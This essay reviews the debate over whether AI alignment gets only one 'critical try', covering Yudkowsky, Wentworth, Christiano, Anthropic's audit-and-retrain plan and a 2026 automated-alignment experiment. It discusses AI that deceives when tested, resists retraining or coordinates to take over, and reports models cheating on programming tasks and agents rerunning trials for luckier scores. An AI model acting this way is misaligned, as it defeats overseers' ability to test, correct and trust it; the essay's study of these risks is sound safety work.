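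Some researchers doubt that even the unilateral kind of first critical try will arise. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety because he thinks current strategies will be enough, has written that people can fail at alignment many times and still be fine. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes his argument that no new model will gain a decisive advantage, because new models need enormous investment, they improve slowly during training, and progress has been very smooth. In the same article, Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, argues that developers can adjust their safeguards gradually as their models improve.

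Garriga-Alonso's reasons apply mostly to a unilateral advantage and less to the other three kinds, which could develop while the rest of the world could still easily defeat any single model. As people hand more work to AI in companies, governments and armies, the systems together could become powerful enough to take over without a sudden gain in any one model's capabilities. A reader of Carlsmith's essay thought the problem might begin even earlier, because competition could reward people for giving up meaningful control before any set of AIs could take it by force.

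### The Viking 1 lander and the Mars Observer

Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 4 May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He tried to explain the idea through engineering projects that nobody could repair once they were under way.

NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for about six years when its battery began to deteriorate. Its designers had foreseen that something might go wrong after launch, so they had built the lander to receive new software by radio. On 11 November 1982, engineers sent an update meant to stop the battery from running down too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive messages, so the engineers could not correct the mistake, and their attempts to regain contact failed.

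Yudkowsky argues that the radio link never made the lander accessible the way a car in a garage is. Engineers could use it to repair many faults from a distance, but not a fault in the link itself. He compares the link to an aeroplane's wings, which hold the plane up without making it weightless. People who plan to correct a powerful AI by retraining it or shutting it down rely on a similar link. If a flaw in the AI's motives leads it to interfere with retraining, it has damaged the means of repairing that flaw. That is one reason agent theorists study corrigibility.

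One commenter objected that the engineers could have prevented the Viking failure, because it came from a software bug or an operator's error on Earth that more careful testing should have found. This makes the lander a poor example of a danger that only the real attempt can reveal. The lander had also worked for six years by then, so the project was hardly a failure. The case still supports Yudkowsky's narrower claim, because a careful plan for correcting mistakes failed when one of the corrections was itself a mistake.

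The Mars Observer is a better example of a danger that earlier tests missed. NASA spent $813 million on the spacecraft and launched it in 1992 after eight years of preparation. Its engineers could learn from earlier probes, test parts in a vacuum on Earth, and rely on almost exact knowledge of the relevant physics. But no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of weightless flight after the stresses of a launch, which probably allowed the fatal fuel leak. Yudkowsky argues that statistical guarantees cannot protect a space probe for the same reason, because they assume that the conditions of use resemble the conditions of testing.

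The case supports theory less than it may seem to, because NASA lost the mission despite having a far better theory of its spacecraft than anyone has of artificial minds. Yudkowsky credits that theory with bringing the project close to success. He thinks AI developers today are more like medieval alchemists, who had plenty of recipes and observations but did not understand the underlying processes, and never got close to making gold from lead. On his account, a very hard first try is reasonable only with good theory, and even then there is a considerable chance of failure.

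Yudkowsky imagines asking an aerospace engineer to use NASA's safety methods to build a contagious virus that makes people immortal. The engineer would refuse, because those methods start from a design that ought to work for well-understood reasons, and nobody has such a design for the virus. Yudkowsky thinks sensible engineers would, for the same reason, refuse to build superintelligence with anything like present methods, so he does not conclude that developers should do more theory and then go ahead.

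### A project with one try and parts with many

Yudkowsky argues that a project can have only one try even if its parts have many. He is answering people who often say that AI developers get many tries, since they release new models every few months and learn from each. A new shoe company can discard a bad design and try another, but it usually gets only one chance to survive as a business before its money runs out. In 1940, France could lose individual soldiers and battles and still learn from them, but it could not lose the war and then fight it again with better fortifications.

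Inferring that a project gets many tries because it includes many small tries is a fallacy of composition, the assumption that a whole has the properties of its parts. If a language model gives bad advice and then gives better advice after retraining, that is evidence that developers can repair that fault, but it doesn't show that they could repair every fault in an AI able to stop them.

Yudkowsky also argues that any test people can survive must differ from the situation they care about, in which the AI could kill everyone. An AI that reasons correctly will know which situation it is in, just as a borrower can tell ten dollars from a billion. Repaying ten dollars shows little about what the borrower would do with a billion, because an intelligent thief would wait for the larger sum.

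He considers the hope that several superintelligent systems would keep one another in check, so that one bad system would not be fatal. He thinks this scheme would still have to work on the first critical try, because people get no second chance if it fails. He also expects it to fail, because the systems could negotiate an arrangement that none of them could improve on without making another worse off, and such a bargain need not leave anything for us. Carlsmith is less pessimistic about preventing coordination, but his second kind of advantage is the one AIs would gain by coordinating.

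Having only one try doesn't by itself make failure likely. A commenter on the essay pointed out that both sides in a war get only one try, and one side often wins. Germany had one try at going through the Ardennes, just as France had one try at stopping it, and Germany succeeded. Carlsmith's example of the bottle of water illustrates the same point. Yudkowsky argues that failure is likely because of the other difficulties he lists, such as the novelty of the problem, the speed of events, and how little anyone understands about what happens inside an AI.

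### How many critical tries there might be

Several commenters tried to define the term more precisely. One described a critical try as an attempt that is likely to prevent further attempts. By this definition, an approaching asteroid may be only a deadline rather than a critical try. If people see it early enough, they can send a spacecraft to deflect it and send another if the first fails. But if they plan to build a shield close to Earth, they cannot find out whether it works until the asteroid arrives, so the shield is a critical try.

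A commenter from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and runs war games about it, distinguished a "first" try from a "critical" one. A try is critical if failure would be unacceptable. The more it differs from everything before it, the more it is a first try. The first rocket to reach orbit was very much a first try, while a space capsule's flight is hardly one if ten identical capsules have already returned safely.

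This commenter thinks the decisive moment with AI will be close to a true first try, partly because an AI, unlike a rocket or a car, can tell a test from real use. He compares this to a space capsule running software that nobody can read, with a hidden setting that is on during every test and off only when astronauts are aboard. Even an honest AI might change its mind in real use, because it would meet arguments and discoveries that it had not seen in any test.

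Another argument is that the leap from a safe AI to a superintelligent one need not happen all at once. According to *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, each generation of AI would need to align only a slightly more capable successor, and AI systems might discover better methods along the way, such as tools for reading the thoughts of a mind like their own.

But if the systems in this chain are already able to take over, each step is another critical try. If generation *i* fails with probability f*ᵢ* and the failures are independent, the chance of getting through *n* generations is

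P = (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f*ₙ*)

The AI Futures commenter guesses that people would have about a two-thirds chance of passing a single critical try if the only added problem were the usual optimism about one's own projects. The chance of passing two would be 4/9, or about 44%. He expects secrecy, poor understanding and, above all, competition between companies to lower the odds further, and he puts the chance of failure under the companies' present plans at 80% or 90%.

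Small steps help only if the risk falls fast enough from one to the next. Another commenter observed that a risk shrinking in proportion to 1/*n* is not enough. If the chances of failure are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, P is 2/(*n* + 2), which is 17% after ten generations and keeps falling toward zero. If the chance of failure instead halves each time, from 1/3 to 1/6 to 1/12, P settles at about 47%. People relying on a chain of AI generations therefore need the later steps to become safer quickly, or the chain to reach a lasting solution after a few steps.

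The assumption of independence matters as much as the numbers. Suppose the one-in-three risk comes entirely from doubt about whether a particular training method produces schemers. If it doesn't, every generation trained that way is safe, so the chance of success stays at two-thirds however many generations there are. The risk would build up again if each generation used a new method, as the commenter expects.

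People can also make a try less of a first try or less critical. The AI Futures commenter suggests doing the first with very realistic tests, combined with ways of keeping an AI from recognizing them. Layers of monitoring, backup safeguards and payments to AI systems for cooperating could do the second. In his view, tools for looking inside a model could turn a fatal failure into an ordinary one by catching it in time. Someone replied that a company that caught a problem this way might carry on regardless, for fear that a rival would overtake it. This objection is about companies rather than the tools, which cannot help if nobody acts on the problems they reveal.

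### The dispute over what critics had claimed

In his essay, Yudkowsky complains at length about being read as saying that humanity should learn nothing from existing AI and get everything right by pure theory. He denies ever having said anything like this. He blames the misunderstanding on the mathematical papers MIRI published around 2015, and says MIRI never meant to build an AI out of the mathematics in them or to prove an AI safe. He thinks mathematics can't do that even in principle, and says MIRI knew this from the start. He had other reasons for thinking mathematically, but he declines to explain them again.

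Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, defended him in the comments by listing remarks that he thought answered a claim nobody had made. The list included Christiano's accusation that Yudkowsky confused the need to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that experiments before then teach nothing. It also included a remark by Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, that the phrase "first critical try" downplays trial and error, and Carlsmith's observation that people can learn from failures that do not kill everyone. Habryka later said that he was less sure about Carlsmith and would need to reread him. A commenter who agreed with Habryka compared the critics to a man whose friend asks whether they will sell enough paintings to pay the rent. Instead of answering, the man tells her that she is underestimating how selling paintings helps to pay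 rent.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found most of the quoted remarks reasonable. He thought the people quoted accepted that there would be a critical try and disagreed only about how much could be learned beforehand. If a kind of misalignment appears early, researchers can study it, though what they learn may or may not carry over to later systems. If it appears late, developers may be able to use the earlier systems to do a great deal of safety work first. He called this a quantitative question and said the essay contained no arguments that could settle it. He also noted that "the first critical try" could refer to the whole project of handing safety research to AI, to the first moment when AI systems could take over if they all conspired, or to the superintelligence they eventually build.

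Marks then restated that he agrees there will be critical tries, since at each level of AI capability there is some probability of an irreversible catastrophe. But he thinks work with weaker AI can substantially reduce that probability, whether through alignment research, strengthening the world's defences, or getting useful labour from the weaker systems. How much it helps depends on the time available, how well people use that time, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. He expected to disagree strongly with Yudkowsky about the size of this effect, and said the essay had not changed his mind.

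A commenter who reread the 2022 list judged that Christiano had mildly exaggerated it and that Marks had summarized it accurately. Yudkowsky grants there that people can gather information from weaker systems, but he is extremely negative about its value. Another participant, after talking with Habryka, pointed out that someone can consistently believe both that experiments are extremely valuable and that the experiments people are likely to do will not be enough. Habryka has a good case against Christiano's description of what Yudkowsky wrote, but Habryka's critics have a better case on the larger question, because the value of preparing with weaker systems was disputed before the essay and still is.

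One commenter summarized Yudkowsky's view as follows: good theory would help a lot with the first critical try, though it would be neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, while experiments without theory would help little because lessons from weaker AI do not apply well to superintelligence. Another replied that the essay was not about this, whether or not Yudkowsky believed it. The summary fits what he wrote about NASA and the alchemists. It also fits his remark to Kosoy that he does not expect solutions on paper to work, as long as "would help" means a theory would be useful if people had one, not that they are likely to find one in time.

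### Why one try does not by itself favour theory

How much a good theory helps can depend on the number of tries. Suppose rehearsal on weaker systems gives people a 30% chance of success on any one try, and a good theory would raise this to 60%. With ten independent tries, the chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, without the theory and over 99.9% with it. The theory would add less than 3 percentage points, compared with 30 if there were only one try.

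Having one try therefore makes theory much more valuable in this example, but it does the same for any other preparation. A better test, such as one an AI cannot distinguish from real use, would also be worth 30 points if it raised the chance of success from 30% to 60%. If rehearsal alone gave a 95% chance, theory could add at most 5 points, even with only one try.

A theory also has to work on the first critical try. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* notes that ordinary science depends on a balance of theory and experiment, in which people try something, see what happens and revise their ideas. Without that feedback, a theorist's errors can go unnoticed as easily as an experimenter's. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* counts this as a fundamental obstacle, because at least some parts of a system's design would rely on a theory of cognition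 working on the first high-stakes attempt.

Altair's argument for agent theory starts from the worry that humanity may get only one try at alignment, but it also relies on his belief that current models don't show the kind of agency he wants to understand. Someone who shares the worry but thinks work on current models is good rehearsal has the same reason to prepare carefully, but no special reason to prefer theorems. The worry therefore favours theory only if rehearsal on weaker systems teaches too little.

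## How much can be learned from weaker systems

Transfer is the degree to which findings about weaker AI systems hold for stronger ones. Experiments on today's models are good preparation for the first critical try if transfer is high, but if it is low, developers could fix every problem they find in them and still be unprepared.

Training methods, habits and findings can all transfer from weaker systems to stronger ones, but evidence that one transfers is not always evidence that another does. A training method transfers if it works about as well on a stronger model, and a habit transfers if a model keeps it while becoming more capable. A finding, such as that penalizing cheating can teach a model to cheat more cleverly, transfers if it remains true of later models. The argument over the sharp left turn is mostly about habits, while the most detailed experiment of 2026 tested training methods.

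### Wentworth's argument about iteration

John Wentworth argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that researchers should concentrate on what trial and error cannot fix. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong, and change it until it works. Wentworth argues that if people can do this with alignment, they will probably survive, because they can fix the problems they see or at least avoid making them worse. Most of the worlds in which AI kills everyone would then be worlds where this process fails, so he concludes that people who want to prevent extinction should mostly work on those.

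Wentworth's readers already knew two ways for iteration to fail. If capabilities jump suddenly, the first system to make the jump has to be right on the first try. And if an AI behaves well in order to deceive people, nobody can find the problem by watching what it does. Wentworth considers these among the most obvious and immediate dangers, but he thinks iteration would fail more reliably because of problems that require neither a sudden jump nor a deceptive AI.

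Training can hide a model's problems without fixing them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon stop writing code that reports errors, so the software fails without warning and customers are no better off. He thinks training a model on people's ratings does the same thing. It fixes some problems, but it also favours answers whose faults people tend to overlook, even if the model is too weak to deceive anyone on purpose. He thinks one of the most likely failures is that a company will see some problems in advance and train away the signs without addressing the causes.

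People may also not know what to look for. Suppose someone asks a future language model for a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The generator works perfectly, but they never thought to ask whether the design could easily become a bomb, and testing the generator wouldn't lead them to ask. An AI could suggest better questions, but this only helps people who can judge the suggestions. A medieval lord who sees an enemy running water through a pile of dung, a step in making gunpowder, has the same problem. If one adviser tells him that the process produces an explosive and another that it is a ritual for seeing from afar, he doesn't know enough to tell which is right. He could test the first claim, but only by mixing explosives from a recipe he doesn't understand.

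Feedback can also come too late. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm took decades of large-scale use to appear, so a laboratory test could not have shown it.

Wentworth took his last reason from Christiano, who had pointed out that trial and error can find the best way to persuade Bob to vote for Alice but cannot help Bob decide whether he should. The election result soon shows whether the persuasion worked, but there is no equally simple test of whether Bob's choice helped create the society he wants. In most fields people know what they want and have to work out how to get it, but Wentworth thinks that working out what we want is a central part of the alignment problem.

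Wentworth argues that humanity has survived companies hiding problems from themselves because it is hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology, so future mistakes of this kind may not be as limited as past ones.

### Testing the inference

Suppose there is an 80% chance that iteration works for alignment, and that the chance of disaster is 5% if it works and 50% if it fails. Worlds where it fails then contribute 10 percentage points of risk (0.2 × 0.5), and worlds where it works contribute 4 (0.8 × 0.05). About 71% of the total risk therefore comes from worlds where iteration fails, which is consistent with Wentworth's argument.

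But iteration fixes a problem only if somebody does the work, and developers in a hurry may skip tests or release a model whose faults they have seen. If this raises the chance of disaster to 30% in worlds where iteration would have worked, those worlds add 24 percentage points to the total risk, and only 29% of disasters happen where iteration fails. Wentworth could answer that iteration also fails when nobody does it. That would make his premise almost true by definition, but the premise would no longer be a reason to prefer unusual research, because ordinary testing and more time would be enough to save many of those worlds.

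Research can also do more good in worlds where iteration works, even though fewer disasters happen there. With the first set of numbers, a project that removes 0.1% of the risk in worlds where iteration fails reduces total risk by 0.01 percentage points. A project that removes 0.5% of the risk in worlds where iteration works, because researchers there get better feedback, reduces total risk by 0.02 percentage points.

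Wentworth's argument also treats iteration as something that either works or fails. Suppose instead that an AI has 20 serious flaws, any one of which would be fatal, and that each round of testing has a chance *q* of finding and removing each remaining flaw. If the chances are independent, the probability that five rounds remove all 20 is

P = [1 − (1 − q)⁵]²⁰

| Chance that one round finds a given flaw | Chance that five rounds remove all 20 |
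|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0% |
| 20% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 60% | 81% |
| 90% | 99.98% |

Better tests that raise *q* from 50% to 60% add 28 percentage points to the chance of success. The same improvement adds 0.04 points if *q* starts at 10%, and 0.02 points if it starts at 90%. As with the logistic success curve, work is most valuable in worlds where iteration half works. *Success without dignity*, an essay about how people might avoid an AI takeover, argues that we are in such a world, where events could go many ways and every improvement helps.

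This reply to Wentworth works only if tests can find every flaw. If no test reveals one of the 20, perhaps because the AI hides it or nobody thinks to ask about it, the chance of removing them all is zero, however good the tests are at finding the others. Much therefore depends on whether the worst flaws are impossible to detect or only hard to detect. The harm from leaded petrol was only hard to detect. People eventually noticed it and removed the lead, but this took decades.

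### The case for learning early

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano, a leading advocate of prosaic methods, accepts that people usually solve technical problems because they are forced to confront their failures. He thinks AI will probably be different because companies can build valuable products without solving alignment. He expects people to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions. He also thinks that having a plan that could work on paper would put people in a much better position if the problem is severe and arrives quickly.

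He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less. Researchers already have small models of alignment failures to study, standards for understanding a network's internal workings that they cannot yet meet, and unanswered theoretical questions. They can get feedback on all of these before the first critical try. But nothing forces them to use that feedback, so a company could still build very powerful AI without having solved the scientific problem.

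Christiano also gives reasons to expect the lessons to hold for stronger systems. Developers can keep training a system as its intelligence rises, so the conditions it is trained in stay close to those it is used in at each stage. He argues that no foreseeable way of building AI requires them to align a weak system and then trust it at a much higher level of intelligence. He compares this to breeding animals. If humans were bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he thinks they would probably be friendly across the present range of human ability. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the programme carefully and without interruption, he thinks it might break down only far beyond that range.

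Christiano also expects training to expose what AI can do, because developers reward impressive work, which selects against any system that hides its skills while it waits for an opportunity. He therefore expects that by the time an AI can design molecular machines, earlier systems will have done something slightly less impressive. This is a good argument about capabilities but a weaker one about motives, since a model that shows all its skills could still conceal what it would do with them.

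Yudkowsky argued that many problems will not show up in advance, because an AI able to deceive people would look more aligned than it is. Christiano answers that people can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, nothing else they know will save them, and if they succeed, they can see the remaining problems and work on them. On this view, hidden problems hardly change the overall chance of success, provided that deception is solved early enough to leave time for the rest.

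Christiano and Wentworth disagree most clearly about how hard it is to check someone else's work. Christiano thinks that in virtually every field of research, checking a solution is much easier than finding one, so people could judge alignment research that an AI produces. In Wentworth's example, a lord cannot practically check what an enemy's technologist claims about gunpowder. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a physicist who reviews a colleague's paper shares the colleague's training, while the lord shares almost nothing with his enemy. An AI slightly better than its supervisors would be like the colleague, and a much better one would be more like the enemy's technologist. Christiano's claim is therefore strongest when AI is close to human level.

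In a comment on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Marks wrote that forecasts of the risk of catastrophe will be substantially worse if they don't model what people do beforehand with weaker AI. He thinks this situation recurs at each new level of capability until there is a catastrophe or people hand over to AI systems that can handle the rest properly.

A simple example can combine his three factors (time, how well people use it, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones), assuming that they multiply. Suppose the risk at some level of capability is 30% without preparation, and the best possible preparation would remove two-thirds of it. If developers make half the effort they could, and half of what they learn applies to the stronger system, they remove a sixth of the risk and it falls to 25%. If 90% of what they learn applies, the risk falls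 to 21%. If nothing applies, it stays at 30% no matter how long or how well they work. Companies and governments can change how much time and effort go into preparation, but nobody can choose how similar the systems will be.

Marks has a reason to expect some similarity. In an older comment that a reader of the essay quoted, he suggested that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to iterate. Children similarly lie clumsily for years before they lie well.

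Yudkowsky thinks weaker systems are far too different from an AI able to kill everyone for us to learn enough from them. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, he imagines philosophers in a Greek city who propose to find a trustworthy dictator by watching how a boy behaves. The boy knows that they are watching and that adults can punish him, and he will have a different brain when he grows up. Yudkowsky also argues that anyone who expects enough to transfer must believe that the step from weaker systems to an AI able to kill everyone changes less than the step from NASA's test chambers to space, a belief he finds absurd.

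The comparison with NASA shows that a small change can ruin a careful plan, but it doesn't measure how much changes between one AI and the next in ways that matter for alignment. One commenter, citing research on forecasting, replied that people can usually learn something from similar cases, so anyone who expects one future step to be crucially different from all earlier ones needs an argument for it. The commenter also asked whether safety researchers at the leading companies learn a great deal from one model that applies to the next.

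### Aligning one successor at a time

People may not need to learn how to align a superintelligence if they can align an AI that will align its successor. The LessWrong user joshc develops this idea in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*. The previous section described how the risk adds up over such a chain. The reasons to expect each step to work are a separate question, because they require transfer only from one generation to the next.

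The most modest version of the plan begins with AI that follows instructions on research tasks that would take a person about a year. People can still check the results of these tasks fairly well. Developers ask the AI to build a system they can trust with two-year tasks. They then ask that system to build one they can trust in fields other than machine learning, such as diplomacy. As the work becomes harder to evaluate, the AI systems put more labour into evaluating it.

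Many copies of a one-year system could supervise a two-year system by working together to grade its answers. They could also ask it difficult forecasting questions taken from history and withhold the outcomes, so that the weaker system can grade answers it could not have produced.

AI systems could also do a great deal of research. If 10,000 of them worked at ten times human speed, they would do 100,000 researcher-years of work a year, and would match the highest estimate of alignment work so far, 27,000 person-years, in little more than three months. Not all research can proceed in parallel, though, and three months at that speed gives each system less than three years of consecutive thought. The essay grants that this could matter, and suggests that the AI systems might help arrange a pause in development.

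Models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, reportedly also follow instructions in other languages and about programming. This is evidence that the habit of following instructions carries over between subjects in a model of fixed ability. The plan also needs habits to persist when a model becomes more capable and has a wider range of options, and the evidence for that is weaker.

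In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would have to surpass human geniuses, and that nobody could trust it before alignment was solved. The writer answers that a great many AI systems doing one-year tasks would be enough to solve it, and sees no reason systems trained on such tasks would suddenly disobey on similar ones.

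A commenter objected that this assumes the solution at the first step. Researchers once trained a simulated robot hand on human ratings, and it learned to look as if it were holding a ball when it wasn't. An AI could likewise learn to write arguments about alignment plans that only look sound. When the commenter wrote, Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, where software could at least detect some of the cheating. The writer replied that slightly weaker systems, not people, will check the work of superintelligent ones, and that people have to align only one AI that is not much smarter than they are.

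This exchange narrows the dispute to the first step, where people can still examine the work and run experiments. But a flaw that people miss there could pass to every later system, and those systems may not find it when they check. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay added that AI would keep improving after people hand over control. Building one AI that cares about us is much easier than ensuring that many competing systems, through every redesign, never build a successor that doesn't.

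### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) sets out a plan for the first link in such a chain, AI at about the level of a human expert. Developers start with a model that has learned only to predict text and train it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Several times during this training, they audit it with many methods at once, for example inspecting its internal workings and questioning it outside its usual role as an assistant.

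If developers find a sign of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, and try again with what they have learned. Once the model shows no warning signs, they release it but keep monitoring it, and if a serious sign appears, they look for the cause again. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain publicly why alignment seems out of reach.

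The hypothesis is that, if powerful AI comes soon, this process will probably reach a model with no warning signs after a reasonably small number of rounds, and that such a model will very probably be aligned. Anthropic was not certain of either claim. In an early example of the process, partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on programming tasks, and developers reduced the cheating by adjusting the training but did not eliminate it.

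Four claims support the plan. Some known technique can probably detect dangerous misalignment before it does irreparable harm. Ordinary training could plausibly produce a misaligned model. Existing techniques can, at least under ideal circumstances, align one well enough. Nobody is likely to understand misalignment well enough in the short term to predict reliably whether a particular attempt at alignment will succeed. The last claim is a direct argument against relying on theory, since it implies a very low F, the chance that extra work finds the theory in time. Anthropic expected its understanding of early powerful AI to resemble today's machine learning more than today's aerospace engineering. Yudkowsky makes nearly the same comparison to argue that nobody should build such a system. Anthropic replied in effect that it cannot count on having the years a deeper understanding would take,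 because of competition and weak regulation.

How much a clean audit proves depends on what people believed before it. Let *a* be the chance that one attempt at training produces an aligned model, and *m* the chance that a misaligned model passes every check. If aligned models always pass, then

P(aligned, given a pass) = a/(a + (1 − a)m)

If six checks each miss half of all misaligned models and their misses are independent, the share of misaligned models that all six miss, *m*, is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. If all six miss the same models, *m* is 50%.

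| Chance that one attempt produces an aligned model | Confidence after a pass, with independent checks | Confidence after a pass, with checks that miss the same models |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 67% |
| 10% | 88% | 18% |
| 1% | 39% | 2% |

An optimist and a pessimist can see the same model pass the same checks and reasonably disagree about whether to trust it. The number of retraining rounds also matters, because each failed attempt is some evidence that *a* is low. Retraining also favours whatever model gets past the checks, which is Wentworth's point about training away the signs of a problem. Anthropic thought that with good versions of all its proposed checks, the loop could plausibly run thousands of times without harm, but that with only two or three checks and some bad luck, even a handful of rounds might be too many. It recommended that researchers build deliberately misaligned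 models that try to evade the checks, but noted that if those models failed, this would be only indirect evidence of safety.

The plan does not assume its methods will work for superintelligence. Anthropic expected both parts of the hypothesis to start failing for systems substantially better than people at reasoning, because such systems could be harder to align and might get past the checks in ways no human tester would think of. It hoped to have trustworthy AI researchers working on the problem by then.

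### What the 2026 evidence shows

Chen, Wen and Kirchner directly tested part of this hope in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery, seeking power, giving in to tricks that get round a model's rules, and exploiting a flawed measure of success. For each kind, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading earlier research, proposing training methods and testing them. Each trial took about half an hour on one processor. The agents could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

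Three to five public tests measured each kind of misbehaviour. The score on each was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

closed = (score − baseline)/(optimum − baseline)

The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these shares, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* shares. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third averages 40% but has a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not do well by neglecting a test. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They then used a test the agents had never seen, and had another AI question the model in simulated conversations.

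On the hidden test, the best-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The improvements held when the researchers applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The methods also beat the untrained models in almost all of the simulated conversations. The conversation result is the most informative of the three because the researchers had used the hidden test to choose which methods to try on larger models, but did not use the conversations to choose anything. A method that agents developed on only one public test did not generalize, so the variety of tests mattered.

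All ten methods also lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. These drops passed the check because it could rule out only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers also caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 trials. In most of these, an agent reran a method hoping for a luckier score. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

Chen and colleagues then had a weaker model train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had already received some alignment training. The best set had about 2,400 examples and raised the early version's score on simulated conversations to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

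This is a small working example of one AI aligning a successor. But the two models are only 2 points apart on Epoch's index, less than two months of progress at the recent rate. The agent also had an automated score to optimize, which the hardest alignment research lacks. The researchers warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They did not test whether the improvements persist through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that worries Hubinger and the Goodfire essayist most.

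People who expect high transfer can say that methods found on weak models worked cheaply on stronger ones, and on tests the agents had not seen. Pessimists can reply that the agents fixed only misbehaviour that people already knew how to measure, which leaves out the unasked questions that concerned Wentworth. None of the larger models had the autonomy or opportunities that would make a hidden motive worth acting on. Both sides are right, because the experiment is good evidence that methods transfer across moderate differences in size but almost no evidence about whether motives transfer too.

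News from OpenAI in September 2026 divides people in a similar way. The company reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessors', and it shelved a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal alignment tests. For an optimist, OpenAI got a warning from weaker systems, detected a problem through testing, and held the model back. This is how the bumpers are meant to work, and it counters the worry that companies will always carry on regardless. A pessimist would point out that one of the checks became less reliable as the model became more capable, and that trouble appeared in a newer model despite what OpenAI had learned from older ones. Yudkowsky and Christiano could both have expected these events, so the events should not change anyone's view much. They are evidence against two more extreme views, that stronger models will be easier to align without special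 effort and that problems will stay invisible until it is too late to stop.

### A direct test of transfer

Developers could measure transfer more directly by fixing their methods and their predictions before a new model exists. They would take a method that reduces some kind of misbehaviour in the current generation, write down how well they expect it to work on the next, apply it unchanged, and let an outside group measure the result with tests that neither the developers nor the model has seen. Let

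T = (share of the gap closed in the stronger model)/(share closed in the weaker model)

If a method closes 60% of the gap in one generation and 54% in the next, T is 0.9. A single value would not be very useful, but values from several generations would show whether T holds steady or falls as models become more capable, and whether it falls faster after developers change how they train the models. Developers would also have to measure how long it takes to repair the method when T drops, because a method that loses a tenth of its effect in each generation is not a serious problem if they can restore it in a week.

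The test should include three conditions that Chen and colleagues' experiment did not combine. The models should go through long reinforcement learning on other tasks after the alignment training, to see whether good habits last. A separate team should secretly plant flaws in some of the models, so that the researchers can count how many the audits miss. The situations should be realistic enough that the models cannot reliably tell them from ordinary use. This last condition is the hardest to meet, and it will become harder as models get better at recognizing tests.

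Years before these models existed, Christiano told AI Impacts that he might change his mind after seeing whether AI systems become deceptive and how they respond to simple oversight. Testing whether simple audits find the planted flaws would supply part of that evidence. His side would gain support if the audits kept finding the flaws as models improved, while Yudkowsky's would gain support if the share found fell from, say, 90% in one generation to 70% in the next and 30% in the one after.

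No test on weaker systems can include an AI that is able to take over, so someone can always say that the step to such an AI will be different. A theorist who believes this could make the belief testable by using the theory to predict, before anyone trains the next model, which habits will fail and at what level of capability.

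## From sharp generalization to theory first, step by step

A researcher who thinks that rehearsal on weaker systems teaches too little still needs several more steps to conclude that theory should come first. The policy she would be defending, theory-first research, is to seek a general understanding of capable minds before relying on experiments with current ones. The full argument for it runs as follows:

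1. Methods that align an AI before the sharp left turn stop working after it.
2. Nobody can repair the failure afterwards.
3. So the makers must know in advance what stays true of a mind as it becomes far more capable.
4. The theory of idealized agents describes what stays true.
5. Researchers can develop that theory in time.
6. So the theory deserves priority over other alignment research.

The first two premises, if true, establish a danger but not a need for theorems. The next three explain why that danger is a reason to study idealized agents, and a person can accept the danger while rejecting any of these three.

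### What the makers would have to know

Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Nobody should want such an AI, but its goal is unusually simple. Diamond is just carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice, and the AI would not have to accept correction. Developers could train a system to make diamond-like things in many environments, but Soares expects it to pursue something else once its capabilities generalized, as people did when they invented birth control. He would consider an AI that predictably kept making diamonds an enormous advance, because its makers would have learned how to keep a highly capable system directed at a goal they chose, which he thinks is harder than choosing the goal.

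Under the third premise, therefore, the makers have to know that the system's aim will last while its skills, its concepts and perhaps its way of learning change.

Soares reviewed about a dozen research plans to see whether they would provide this. He wrote most of the review as dialogues with imagined versions of the researchers and warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of them, so it is a better guide to his views than to theirs.

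| Plan | What its supporters hope | Soares's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful AI | Developers train an AI to tell the truth, then ask whether it is plotting anything | Nobody has given a reason why truthfulness would survive the left turn better than other traits, and truth is harder to define than diamond |
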